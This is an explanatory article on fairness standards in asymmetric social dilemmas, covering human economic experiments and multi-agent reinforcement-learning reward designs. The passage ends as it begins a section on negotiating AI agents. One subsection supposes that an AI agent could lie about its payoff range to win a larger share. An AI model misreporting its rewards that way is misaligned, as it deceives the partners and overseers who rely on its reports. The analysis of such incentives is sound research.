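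Enforcing equal payoffs can be harder when the advantage shifts between players over time. Nakamura and Ueda study two games that alternate from round to round and together amount to a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. They derive the exact condition under which a player can enforce equal payoffs in the infinitely repeated game, and find cases in which neither player can.

This happens, for example, if the first player earns more than the other player in one game when both make the same move and less when they make different moves, and the reverse holds in the other game. The first player then can't reliably push the payoff gap in one direction by cooperating or defecting, because the effect depends on whether the other player makes the same move. Even tit-for-tat, which always equalises payoffs in the endlessly repeated symmetric prisoner's dilemma, doesn't always do so when the games alternate.

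## What do people treat as fair when payoffs are unequal?

A real person in X's position may not want equal payoffs, or may never work out how to enforce them. Experimenters have tested what people want by having them play unequal games for real money. The results depend heavily on the game. Some people aim for equal payoffs, some for equal contributions, some for contributions in proportion to their means, and some for as much as they can get.

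### Unequal pairs

Beckenkamp and colleagues had 54 students at the University of Bonn play a prisoner's dilemma 40 times with the same partner. Nine pairs played for high payoffs and nine for low payoffs, which were two thirds as large. In the other nine pairs, one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones.

| Moves | Both high | Both low | Mixed (favoured player first) |
|---|---|---|---|
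| (C, C) | 12, 12 | 8, 8 | 12, 8 |
| (C, D) | 0, 18 | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| (D, C) | 18, 0 | 12, 0 | 18, 0 |
| (D, D) | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Cooperation rate | 59% | 70% | 39% |

The mixed game differs from the equal ones only in scale, because each player has the payoffs of one of the equal games. The fair line does not depend on scale, so players who judged outcomes by it would have no reason to cooperate less in the mixed game. Yet players did cooperate less, probably because they compared amounts of money. The evidence is thin, with only nine pairs per game, and the difference between the mixed game and the high-payoff game alone is not statistically significant. But the result is consistent with an earlier experiment by Talley (1974), reviewed by Beckenkamp and colleagues, in which players cooperated more in equal games and less in unequal ones when they knew each other's payoffs.

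The less favoured players seem to have minded the inequality more. After a round of mutual cooperation, the less favoured players defected alone nine times and the favoured players twice. After mutual defection, the favoured players tried cooperating 28 times and the less favoured players 11 times. A handful of pairs made most of these moves, so the counts suggest a tendency at best. Sheposh and Gallo (1973) found a similar pattern among 80 people who played 50 rounds. When one player's payoffs were three times the other's, the favoured players cooperated 37% of the time and the less favoured players 25%.

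Players in the mixed game could have averaged 9 each if the favoured player had always cooperated and the other had defected in every fourth round. No pair achieved this, although one participant wrote that they wanted to maximise profits on the condition that both players earned the same. One pair took turns cooperating for the last 20 rounds, which paid the favoured player an average of 9 and the other 6. This is on the fair line, halfway between mutual defection at (6, 4) and mutual cooperation at (12, 8), but each player earned a quarter less than mutual cooperation would have paid.

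Costs and benefits add up in this game as in the donation game, so the payoffs are on the fair line whenever both players cooperate equally often. On average, the favoured players cooperated in 40.6% of rounds and the others in 36.9%. Equal payoffs would have required the others to cooperate in only about 23%, so the averages were much closer to the fair line than to equality. But we can infer little from this about what the players wanted, because a pair who always defect are also on the fair line.

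Other pairs have found ways to equalise their payoffs. In an experiment by Lave (1965), mutual cooperation paid one player 2 and the other 5. Some pairs accepted this, and some took turns defecting, which paid each player 2.5. One pair cooperated for five rounds and let the less favoured player defect alone in the sixth, so each averaged 3.33. In most pairs, the players failed to understand each other's signals. Murnighan and King (1992) found that cooperation in unequal games was rare when players could not talk to each other. So players who end up with unequal payoffs may have wanted equal ones but been unable to agree on a pattern.

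*Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 770 students, that found no sign that inequality itself discourages cooperation. A lone defector got 10, a lone cooperator got 0, and mutual defection paid 3 each. Mutual cooperation paid 9 each or 6 each in the equal versions, and 9 to one player and 6 to the other in the unequal version. The players in the unequal version therefore gained 6 and 3 over mutual defection, the same ratio as in the running example. The table shows first-round cooperation rates by the probability that the game would continue after each round.

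| Payoffs from mutual cooperation | Continues with probability 0.1 | Continues with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 40% | 70% |
| 6 and 6 | 11% | 34% |
| 9 and 6 | 12% | 32% |
| 9 and 6, swapping roles every round | – | 50% |

People cooperated about as often when mutual cooperation paid one player 9 and the other 6 as when it paid both 6. Self-interest explains this well. Whatever the partner gets, cooperation is worthwhile for a player who gets 6 from it only if the probability that the game continues is at least 4/7, compared with 1/7 for a player who gets 9. Mutual cooperation requires both players, so the player with the weaker incentive limits it. Bland and colleagues estimate that only 28% of the players who got 9 in the unequal game used strategies that start with cooperation, compared with 79% of players in the 9-and-9 game, who had the same payoffs but partners with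 a stronger incentive to cooperate. Self-interest also explains why people cooperated more when they swapped roles, since each could then expect an average of 7.5.

Before the main game, participants played two short games that measured how much they disliked being behind and being ahead. Those who disliked being behind were no less likely to cooperate, while those who disliked being ahead were somewhat more likely to, in both equal and unequal games. Bland and colleagues conclude that people care about treating others fairly but not about inequality itself.

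That is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Even with a continuation probability of 0.8, a game lasted only five rounds on average, and the main measure was the first move. To equalise payoffs in the unequal game, the less favoured player has to defect alone in about 3 of every 13 rounds. Someone who planned to do this could still cooperate in the first round, and the game would usually end before the plan made much difference. The experiment is good evidence that inequality does not stop people from starting to cooperate. The small Bonn experiment is more informative about what happens over a long relationship.

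### Sharing the cost of a common pot

In a public goods game, players choose how much to give as well as whether to give, so the standards are easier to tell apart. In the game described earlier, one player receives 36 units per round and the other 12, every unit in the pot grows to 1.6, and the players split the pot evenly. If the poorer player gives 6 of their 12 units, how much the richer player should give depends on the standard.

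| Standard | Richer player gives | Richer player's payoff | Poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 6 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Contributions in proportion to income | 18 | 37.2 | 25.2 |
| Equal payoffs | 30 | 34.8 | 34.8 |

In a two-player game of this kind, the payoffs are on the fair line exactly when both players give the same fraction of their income. For example, if both give half, each gains half of what full contributions would bring. The payoffs are also equal when both give everything, because neither player keeps any income and each takes half of the pot.

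Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds of such a game. The two players received either 50 units each, or 75 and 25. Their contributions grew by a factor of 1.6 for both players, or by 1.9 for one and 1.3 for the other. Pairs did best when the more productive player also had the larger income. In those pairs, most of the richer players matched the fraction their partner gave, so if the poorer player gave all 25 units, the richer one gave all 75.

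When the less productive player had the larger income, contributions were much lower and followed no clear norm. In 12.4% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 units and the richer player also gave 25, a third of their income. These players may have thought equal amounts were fair, but the richer player also had a selfish reason not to give everything. If both players give everything, each gets (1.9 × 25 + 1.3 × 75)/2 = 72.5, which is less than the 75 the richer player starts with. With the incomes reversed, each gets 87.5, so both gain, and in that case people did follow the proportional standard.

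Wang and colleagues ran the same five combinations with 550 students in Beijing and got similar results. Pairs gave about 70% of their income when the more productive player was richer and about 55% when the less productive player was. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds when the more productive player was richer, 18.3% when the less productive player was, and 26.1% when only incomes differed. In all three cases, the richer players gave more units than their partners but a smaller share of their income. They therefore did better than they would have on the fair line, and equal payoffs would have required them to give an even larger share.

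To find out what the players cared about, Wang and colleagues simulated learners who responded to each other's contributions and tried to maximise

u_i = π_i − β·|c_1 − c_2|/max(e_1, e_2) − γ·|c_1/e_1 − c_2/e_2|,

where e is a player's income and c is the contribution. The number β measures how much players dislike giving different amounts, and γ how much they dislike giving different fractions. The simulations matched the gains in the experiment best with β = 0 and γ = 14, so a concern for equal fractions was enough to explain most of the results.

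This is the best evidence that people follow something like the fair line, but it has two weaknesses. The formula has no term for unequal payoffs, so Wang and colleagues compared proportional contributions with equal contributions but not with equal payoffs. In many rounds, both players gave everything, which satisfies the proportional standard and the equal-payoff standard.

### When the standards disagree

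Wang and colleagues studied a version of the game in which each player gets a reward of 20 if total contributions reach a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the incomes are again 36 and 12, both players are equally productive, and the threshold is 24. If each gives 12, the poorer player gives everything and ends up with 20, while the richer player ends up with 44. If each gives half their income, the poorer player ends up with 26 and the richer player with 38. Both would end up with 32 if the richer player gave all 24 units, but the richer player would rather let the project fail and keep 36.

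Pairs with unequal incomes missed the threshold more often than pairs with equal incomes, especially in the early rounds. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* (2023), which describes an earlier experiment of this kind, attributes the failures to mismatched expectations. One player may think it fair for both to give the same amount, while the other thinks it fair for both to give the same share of their income. Most pairs eventually learned to coordinate. In Wang and colleagues' data, the most common outcome in every version of the game was for both players to give half of their income.

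By contrast, players who differed only in productivity quickly settled on giving equal amounts, even though this was wasteful. In Wang and colleagues' version, both players had 24 units, one player's contributions counted three times as much as the other's, and the threshold was 48. The players could reach it by giving 12 each, a total of 24, but the more productive player could have reached it alone by giving 16. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology interprets this as a preference for the egalitarian outcome over the efficient one. But giving 12 each meant equal amounts, equal shares of income and equal payoffs of 32, so the result doesn't show which kind of equality people had in mind. People may have coordinated quickly because giving 12 each met all three standards.

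This helps to explain why inequality has opposite effects in the two kinds of game. When the pot grows with every contribution, giving the more productive player the larger income raises the total gain, because both players can give everything and more of the money then comes from the player whose contributions add most to the pot. With a threshold, the same unequal incomes lower the total gain compared with full equality, because the players first have to agree on who gives how much. Wang and colleagues found both effects again in groups of four, with another 588 students.

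### Equal contribution or equal burden

The same amount of work can be harder for one person than for another. In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a costly task. *Equitable Burden-Sharing in “Take-One-for-the-Team” Situations* reports several studies of groups of three in which each member receives 80 coins if anyone pulls a lever. Pulling it costs Player A 10 coins and Players B and C 50 coins each. The table shows three ways to share the task over 63 rounds.

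| Standard | Times A, B and C volunteer | Net benefits of A, B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 63, 0, 0 | 4,410, 5,040, 5,040 | 14,490 |
| Equal burden | 45, 9, 9 | 4,590, 4,590, 4,590 | 13,770 |
| Equal contribution | 21, 21, 21 | 4,830, 3,990, 3,990 | 12,810 |

In a pilot study, 312 people compared such options as outsiders. They liked equal burden best and equal contribution least, and ranked the options the same way when A's cost was 30. In the main survey, people imagined being A, one of the other players, or an outside observer. In all three positions, they most often reported trying to make the net benefits as equal as possible. The studies use "equity" for this outcome and "equality" for equal contribution. In Dimou and McAvoy's terms, however, equal burden is equality, because all three players get the same payoff.

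These answers count against the fair line, where both players in a donation game help equally often. If people think those with higher costs should volunteer less, they would probably also object to players helping equally often despite unequal costs.

People's behavior was less clear-cut when they played for money. In a study of 84 groups that played 22 rounds, A's cost was 10 in some groups and 30 in the others. Where it was 10, A volunteered in 68% of rounds after the first, close to the 71% needed for equal burden. But each of the high-cost players volunteered in 28%, twice the 14% needed, mostly because the players failed to coordinate. In a later experiment, players in groups with these costs moved one after another and could see whether anyone had already volunteered, and the high-cost players' rate was only 13%.

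These averages fit equal burden well, but they combine groups that behaved very differently. Even when players moved one after another, about 40% of rounds belonged to runs in which the same player volunteered every time. In an experiment by Diekmann and Przepiorka (2016) with the same costs, the share was 62%, and it fell to 33% when the low-cost player's cost rose from 10 to 30. Regardless of what people say in surveys, many groups evidently let one player do all the volunteering when that player's cost was low.

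### Power to replace a partner

In all the experiments so far, players who were unhappy with a partner could cooperate less, but they couldn't replace the partner. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave one player that power in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. A central player played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30, mutual defection paid each €0.10, a lone defector got €0.50 and a lone cooperator got nothing. In 29 groups, a third partner waited, earning nothing, and every ten rounds the central player could swap that person in for one of the other two. In the other 17 groups, the central player couldn't replace anyone.

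Hilbe and colleagues counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. By this test, 13 of the 29 central players with the power to replace partners were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. The extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners cooperated in 59% and earned 16.1 cents. In the other groups with replacement, central players and their partners both averaged 22.1 cents.

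The payoffs in each two-player game were symmetric, so the fair line and equality both meant equal payoffs. The extortioners could take a larger share without believing it was fair. Their partners put up with this because they risked being replaced, which paid nothing, while even mutual defection paid something. So when one side regularly gets more, we can't infer that either side considers this fair. However, 16 of the 29 central players had the same power and didn't use it to extort their partners, which self-interest alone doesn't easily explain. In their review of earlier experiments, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) note that the effects of power vary (*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*).

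### How to test the fair line

None of these experiments tests the fair line directly. The table sorts the findings by the standard people followed and compares each with the line.

| Standard | Where people followed it | Does the fair line agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | Surveys on the volunteer's dilemma; a few pairs in unequal prisoner's dilemmas | No |
| Equal contributions | Threshold games with equal incomes and unequal productivity | Yes, but so does equality |
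| Contributions in proportion to means | Pots that grow with every contribution, especially if the richer player is more productive | Yes |
| Own advantage | Short prisoner's dilemmas; games with the power to replace a partner | Only if both players cooperate equally often |

In the running example, people might choose mutual cooperation because it is on the fair line, because it gives the largest total, or because it is the simplest thing to agree on. Reaching it therefore doesn't show what they treat as fair. A more direct test could limit how often one player can help. Suppose X and Y play 12 rounds and X can help in only 6 of them. The experimenter then asks Y, or an outsider with no stake in the game, how often Y should help.

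| Rounds in which Y helps | X's total payoff | Y's total payoff | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 18 | Y's own advantage |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | The fair line |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | Equality |
| 12 | 18 | 6 | Largest total |

The experimenter could also make each of Y's points worth twice as much money as each of X's. Y would still help in 6 rounds under the fair line, but would now have to help in 10 or 11 for the two to earn equal amounts.

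Someone who answers 6 both times may believe that both players should help equally often, whatever the payoffs from mutual defection or mutual cooperation. To distinguish this belief from judging by the fair line, the experimenter could show outsiders the payoff table and have them divide 2 points per round between X and Y. The fair line gives X 0.67 and Y 1.33. If Y got 1 point instead of 0 from mutual defection, the line would give X 0.5 and Y 1.5. People who judge by the line should therefore give Y more when Y gets more from mutual defection, even though neither player has done anything differently.

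## What do learning agents do when they are rewarded for equality or for fairness?

Programmers can build a standard of fairness into artificial agents' rewards and see what the agents learn to do, whereas experimenters have to work out which standard human players are following. When the agents differ, rewarding them for equal payoffs can lead them to attack each other or stop playing. Agents have cooperated more when their rewards were based on a comparison of how well each was doing relative to what was possible for it. That comparison is similar to the fair line but does not always match it.

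In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to earn more. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced simple video games in which several agents learn at once and face the same conflict as in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether an agent cooperates in these games depends on its whole policy, not on any single move. Three such games are relevant here.

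| Game | How agents earn rewards | What cooperating means |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Collecting coins of either colour | Leaving the other agent's coins alone |
| Harvest | Eating apples, which regrow only near other apples | Not stripping an area bare |
| Cleanup | Eating apples, which grow only if the river is clean | Cleaning the river, which earns nothing |

Agents that learn only from their own rewards usually fail to cooperate in these games. Researchers have therefore added a social term to the reward, based on how the other agents are doing.

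### Rewards for equality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had used to describe people. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1)·Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1)·Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where r_i is its own reward and the sums run over all other agents j. The number α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

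Agents in a video game earn rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would mean little. The formula therefore compares smoothed rewards,

e_i(t) = δ·e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t),

where δ is slightly below 1. This is a running total in which older rewards gradually fade.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five interchangeable agents. In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead worked well, and two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined others who ate too much, which kept the apples growing. But the fines destroyed much of what the group gained.

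In a smaller game, one player had twice as many apples as the other, who could press a button to remove them. Agents penalized for being behind pressed the button, even though they gained no apples from doing so. Hughes and colleagues warned that designers must choose the mix of such agents carefully in games with asymmetric outcomes.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used an idea from psychology called social value orientation. They turned the division of rewards into an angle,

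θ_i = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and gave agent i the reward u_i = r_i − w·|θ* − θ_i|, where θ* is a target angle and w is a weight. A target of 45° asks for equal rewards, and a target of 90° asks for everything to go to the others.

The table shows results for populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. The Harvest game was a variant in which apples grow in separate patches. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

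| Target angles | Total reward, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Agents with a target of 45° shared most equally in Harvest but produced less than half as much as those with a target of 90°. In Cleanup, the 45° agents produced almost nothing, so there was no payoff gap between them.

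In response, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined a concern for equality with a concern for others' rewards (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*). Their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared the rewards more equally. But these agents were interchangeable too, so equal rewards coincided with equal conduct.

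### Why equality can reward defection

In the running example, where the players differ, X gets 1 and Y gets 2 if both cooperate, and inequity aversion changes X's payoff to 1 − α. If X defects while Y cooperates, X gets 2 and Y gets −1, so X's payoff becomes 2 − 3β. X therefore gains 1 + α − 3β by defecting, which is α more than the 1 − 3β that Y gains by defecting against a cooperating X.

With β = 0.4, Y does better by cooperating, but X does so only if α is below 0.2, because the penalty for being behind, α, gives X an extra reason to defect. If α is above 1, X prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the symmetric game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, α does not affect whether a player defects against a cooperator, because neither player is behind when both cooperate.

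Social value orientation has a similar problem. When both agents cooperate fully, X's angle is about 63° and Y's is about 27°, so a target of 45° penalizes both. A designer could avoid this by giving X a target of 63° and Y a target of 27°, which would reward them for staying on the fair line. McKee and colleagues gave agents different targets to vary how much the agents valued others' rewards, not to allow for unequal payoffs.

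Demir and colleagues make the same point with the suspect who has a previous conviction. If both suspects stay silent, this suspect serves six years and the other serves one. If only this suspect confesses, the sentences become five years and three. A raw comparison makes the one who confessed look like the victim. Confessing also narrows the gap from five years to two, so an agent penalized for being behind has an extra reason to confess.

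### Judging agents by their own range

Demir and colleagues change both older rewards in three ways. They first replace each agent's smoothed reward, within the social term only, by its position in the range that the agent has experienced so far:

ê_i(t) = (e_i(t) − lowest e_i so far)/(highest e_i so far − lowest e_i so far).

A score of 0 means the agent is doing as badly as it ever has, and 1 means it is doing as well as it ever has. In the prison game, scoring each suspect against the full range of sentences they could receive removes the extra five years from the comparison. Both suspects score 0.67 if both stay silent and 0.33 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor scores 1 and the other scores 0.

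This also removes an ambiguity in the reward angle. With raw rewards, the angle is negative both when an agent gains while the others lose and when it loses while they gain. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce negative angles.

The second change is a multiplier for each agent's social term. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence over the game should meet a stricter standard, much as people with high incomes pay a higher rate under a progressive tax.

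The third change limits what agents know about each other's rewards. The older methods give every agent everyone's smoothed rewards at every step. In the new version, an agent receives the current score of each agent it can see. For each agent it can't see, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

### What the agents did

Demir and colleagues compared the modified rewards with the two older ones and with agents that learned only from their own rewards. They ran each set-up ten times. Coins had two agents. Harvest had ten, five of each type, and they could zap each other out of the game for 25 steps.

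| Game | Difference between the agents |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent earns 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5; losing a coin costs them 1 and 3 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5 |
| Coins, unequal spawning | After one agent takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal zapping | Five agents can zap over a wider area |

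For Coins, they measured average returns and the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's colour. For Harvest, they measured returns, how often agents zapped each other, how many agents were in play ("peace"), and how late in the game agents collected apples ("sustainability").

In Coins with unequal rewards, plain learners took every coin and averaged a return of about zero, because their gains and losses cancelled out. If the agents collect equally many coins at random, the high-reward agent gains 1.5 for each coin it takes and loses 3 for every second coin the other agent takes. The low-reward agent likewise gains 0.5 and loses 1.

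Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but the high-reward agent cooperated less. With the modified version, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. The next table suggests why. It shows how far each action shifts the reward gap in the agent's favour, first in raw rewards and then with each agent's rewards divided by its multiplier of 0.5 or 1.5, which is roughly what normalising does here.

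| Action | Raw shift | Shift after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| High-reward agent takes its own coin | 1.5 | 1 |
| High-reward agent takes the other's coin | 2.5 | 3 |
| Low-reward agent takes its own coin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low-reward agent takes the other's coin | 3.5 | 3 |

With raw rewards, a high-reward agent that is ahead is penalized even for collecting its own coins, and the penalty for taking the other's coins is less than twice as large. A low-reward agent that is behind closes the gap seven times faster by taking the other's coins than by collecting its own. After rescaling, the agents stay level if each collects its own coins at the same rate, and for both agents, stealing is equally easy to distinguish from collecting their own coins.

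Social value orientation did only slightly better than plain learning in this game, and the modified version did better than both. When both agents cooperate fully, the high-reward agent should earn about three times as much as the other, so the modified rewards lead to very unequal payoffs, as intended.

### Why some agents stopped and others attacked

In Harvest with unequal rewards, low-reward agents under inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the high penalty for falling behind. With their settings (α = 3 and δ ≈ 0.89), if all ten agents ate apples at the same rate, a low-reward agent would earn 0.5 for each apple it ate and lose about 15 in penalties.

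But this doesn't fully explain why the agents stopped. As long as a low-reward agent stays behind, eating another apple also reduces its later penalties by about 7, so an agent that had learned how its rewards work would eat more. The agents probably stopped because this is hard to learn. Every apple that a high-reward agent eats adds about 4 to a low-reward agent's penalties, so the low-reward agent keeps getting large penalties whatever it does and can't easily learn which of its own actions help.

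Temporary differences in roles, as well as unequal rewards, can cause such failures. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found that interchangeable agents in Cleanup also stopped eating when they could see each other's rewards and had a strong penalty for being ahead. An agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Agents that compare smoothed rewards can therefore mistake this temporary difference for an inequality.

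Under social value orientation, low-reward agents kept playing but aimed their zaps at high-reward agents. Both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Zapping closes the reward gap quickly because an agent's smoothed reward falls to about 6% of its earlier value during 25 steps without apples.

The reward angle explains why low-reward agents target high-reward agents. If all agents eat at the same rate, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65°. Zapping a high-reward agent lowers it to about 61° by the end of the 25 steps, while zapping another low-reward agent lowers it only to about 63.5°. High-reward agents have no such reason to zap, since their angle is already below 45°.

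With modified inequity aversion, both types of agent actively ate apples and zapped less. With modified social value orientation, high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game than low-reward agents, and the apples lasted longer.

The modified rewards also helped when the agents had different abilities. In Harvest, inequity aversion had increased the difference in behaviour between agents with wide and normal zaps, and the modified version removed this difference. In Coins, agents learned to cooperate faster.

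The Coins game also showed that it can be hard to tell which agent has the advantage. Among plain learners, the agent whose stealing made its own coins appear ended up with less than the other agent, which collected most of those coins.

### Range normalisation is not the fair line

Demir and colleagues call their standard fairness, and Dimou and McAvoy use the same name for theirs. Neither standard depends on the units of a player's payoffs. But the fair line compares payoffs with the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, while range normalisation compares them with an agent's worst and best payoffs.

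The two standards disagree in the running example. X's payoffs run from −1 to 2 and Y's from −1 to 3. If we normalise by these ranges, the four outcomes become:

| Moves (X, Y) | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| (C, D) | 0 | 1 |
| (D, C) | 1 | 0 |
| (D, D) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

By this measure, Y is slightly ahead under mutual cooperation and X under mutual defection, although both outcomes are on the fair line. Scores are equal when (π_X + 1)/3 = (π_Y + 1)/4. In terms of the cooperation rates x and y, this is 13x = 11y + 1, so if Y always cooperates, X equalizes the scores by cooperating in 12 of 13 rounds.

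| Standard | How often X cooperates if Y always does | Payoffs (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 75% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Equal scores | 92% | 1.08, 1.77 |
| The fair line | 100% | 1, 2 |

Equal scores therefore give payoffs between equality and the fair line here, but much closer to the fair line. These payoffs are also close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs of 1.11 and 1.67, although that rule measures each player's gain from the disagreement point instead of from the player's worst payoff.

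The two standards agree when mutual defection and mutual cooperation fall at the same points in both players' ranges. In the donation game, mutual defection normalises to c_X/(b_Y + c_X) for X and c_Y/(b_X + c_Y) for Y. Setting these equal gives

b_X·c_X = b_Y·c_Y,

and mutual cooperation then matches too. Put differently, the benefit each player receives must be the same multiple of the cost that player pays. For example, if X gives 6 at a cost of 1 and Y gives 3 at a cost of 2, each of Y's payoffs is twice the corresponding payoff of X. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and 4, and both players score 0.75.

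In both games with unequal rewards, Demir and colleagues multiplied all of one agent's possible gains and losses by 0.5 and all of the other's by 1.5. The prison example only adds a constant. In all three cases, range normalisation and the fair line should agree if the agents have experienced their full ranges. In the games with unequal spawning or zapping, both types do equally well when everyone cooperates, so even equality is compatible with full cooperation. The results are therefore good evidence against comparing raw rewards, but they can't show whether range normalisation or the fair line works better.

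### Learned ranges and hand-set weights

An agent's range comes from its own experience, which can be misleading. Suppose that in the running example Y has always defected, while X has sometimes cooperated. X has only received −1 or 0, so mutual defection is the best outcome X has experienced and scores 1 for X. Y has received 0 or 3, so the same outcome scores 0 for Y. X now seems much better off than Y, even though Y has exploited X, and a penalty for being ahead would push X to help Y again.

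Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settled quickly during training. That makes the scores stable, but even an agent that never gets the chance to do well can have a stable range.

Demir and colleagues chose the multipliers to suit the game and the degree of asymmetry. For inequity aversion in Coins, they used 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward agent. In the game with unequal spawning, they used 8 for the agent with the special ability and 13.5 for the standard agent. They suggest that future agents could learn the multipliers.

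Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, propose taking such weights from human data instead. They used 40 people's happiness ratings to estimate how much worse people feel when their own choice, rather than their partner's, leads to a bad result for the partner. Agents trained with the resulting weight of 1.118 chose a safe option 46% of the time, compared with 48% for people. This close match could easily be luck, because the data hardly constrain the weight (its standard error was 7.39) and Mehta and Shah trained each kind of agent only once.

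Demir and colleagues tested their three changes together, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. But in Coins, both agents can see the whole grid, so passing on estimates can't explain the improvement. In Harvest with unequal zapping, the two types had similar ranges, so allowing for different ranges probably mattered little. The multipliers may have caused much of the improvement there, since they made the social term at least four times as strong for agents with inequity aversion. A fairer test would give the older rewards agent-specific weights too, and then add normalisation separately.

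### Could an agent gain by misreporting?

In these experiments the program passes on the scores automatically, and agents learn only how to act in the game. Agents with different owners might have a reason to lie about their payoffs. Suppose X and Y agree to aim for equal scores, but X claims that its best possible payoff is 5 when it is really 2, which makes X's scores look too low. If Y always cooperates, equal scores then require X to cooperate in only about 55% of rounds, so X gets 1.45 instead of 1.08 and Y gets 0.64 instead of 1.77.

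X gains by exaggerating one end of its payoff range, but it would gain nothing by multiplying all its reported payoffs by ten, because the range would grow in proportion. A player could also distort the fair line by lying about its payoff from mutual defection or mutual cooperation. In the donation game, however, players don't need these reports, because they can check fairness by counting how often each of them cooperates.

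Mohamed and colleagues use a different method that also doesn't require agents to report their rewards. They point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to share their objectives. During training, their agents see what others do but not the rewards others get. Each agent learns a model of its own rewards and uses it to estimate how it would be doing in another agent's place.

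In Cleanup with five interchangeable agents, the best inequity-averse version of this method led every agent to collect about a fifth of the apples and do about a fifth of the cleaning. The group earned about 12% less than the most productive group. In that group, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents. These agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much. This also happened when agents could see each other's true rewards. Equal shares of apples with unequal payoffs roughly match the fair line, although nobody had programmed the agents to follow it.

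### A shared goal instead of comparisons

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) raises a more technical objection to inequity aversion and to Demir and colleagues' version of it. In both, the reward for an action depends on earlier events, through the smoothed rewards and, in the newer version, the ranges. The usual mathematical guarantees for learning assume that the reward depends only on the present situation and the actions taken.

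Xu and colleagues instead train all agents to maximise one shared goal, the sum over agents of V^(1 − α)/(1 − α), where V is an agent's expected return and α sets how much the goal favours agents with low returns. At α = 0 the goal is the total return, and as α grows it approaches the return of the worst-off agent. At α = 1 the goal becomes the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is largest when their product is largest, as in Nash's rule with gains counted from zero.

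In the running example, mutual cooperation is the best outcome under this goal for any α up to about 1.58. Above that, the best outcome has X defecting sometimes, and the payoffs move towards 1.25 each as α increases. Xu and colleagues tested α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, all of which would lead to payoffs of 1 and 2 in this game, on the fair line.

In Harvest, their agents ate slightly more apples than agents trained to maximise the total, and shared them more equally. In Cleanup, the gain in total was minimal. Training often became unstable with α above 1, because the goal then depends heavily on whichever agent is learning worst. The method also requires positive rewards and agents that can see the full state of the game. Because every agent pursues the same goal, the method is better suited to a designer who controls all the agents than to a player in X's position, whose partner may want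 something else.

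## What happens when AI agents negotiate with different standards of fairness?

When X and Y have different designers, they may follow different standards of fairness, and both can end up with almost nothing even if each standard is defensible.

### When equality meets tit-for-tat

Suppose X's designer wants equal payoffs and Y's designer wants payoffs on the fair line. X uses the equality strategy, which holds X's cooperation rate at three quarters of Y's. Y uses tit-for-tat, which comes close to the fair line in long games. The cooperation rates then satisfy

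x = 0.75y and y = (1 − λ) + λx.

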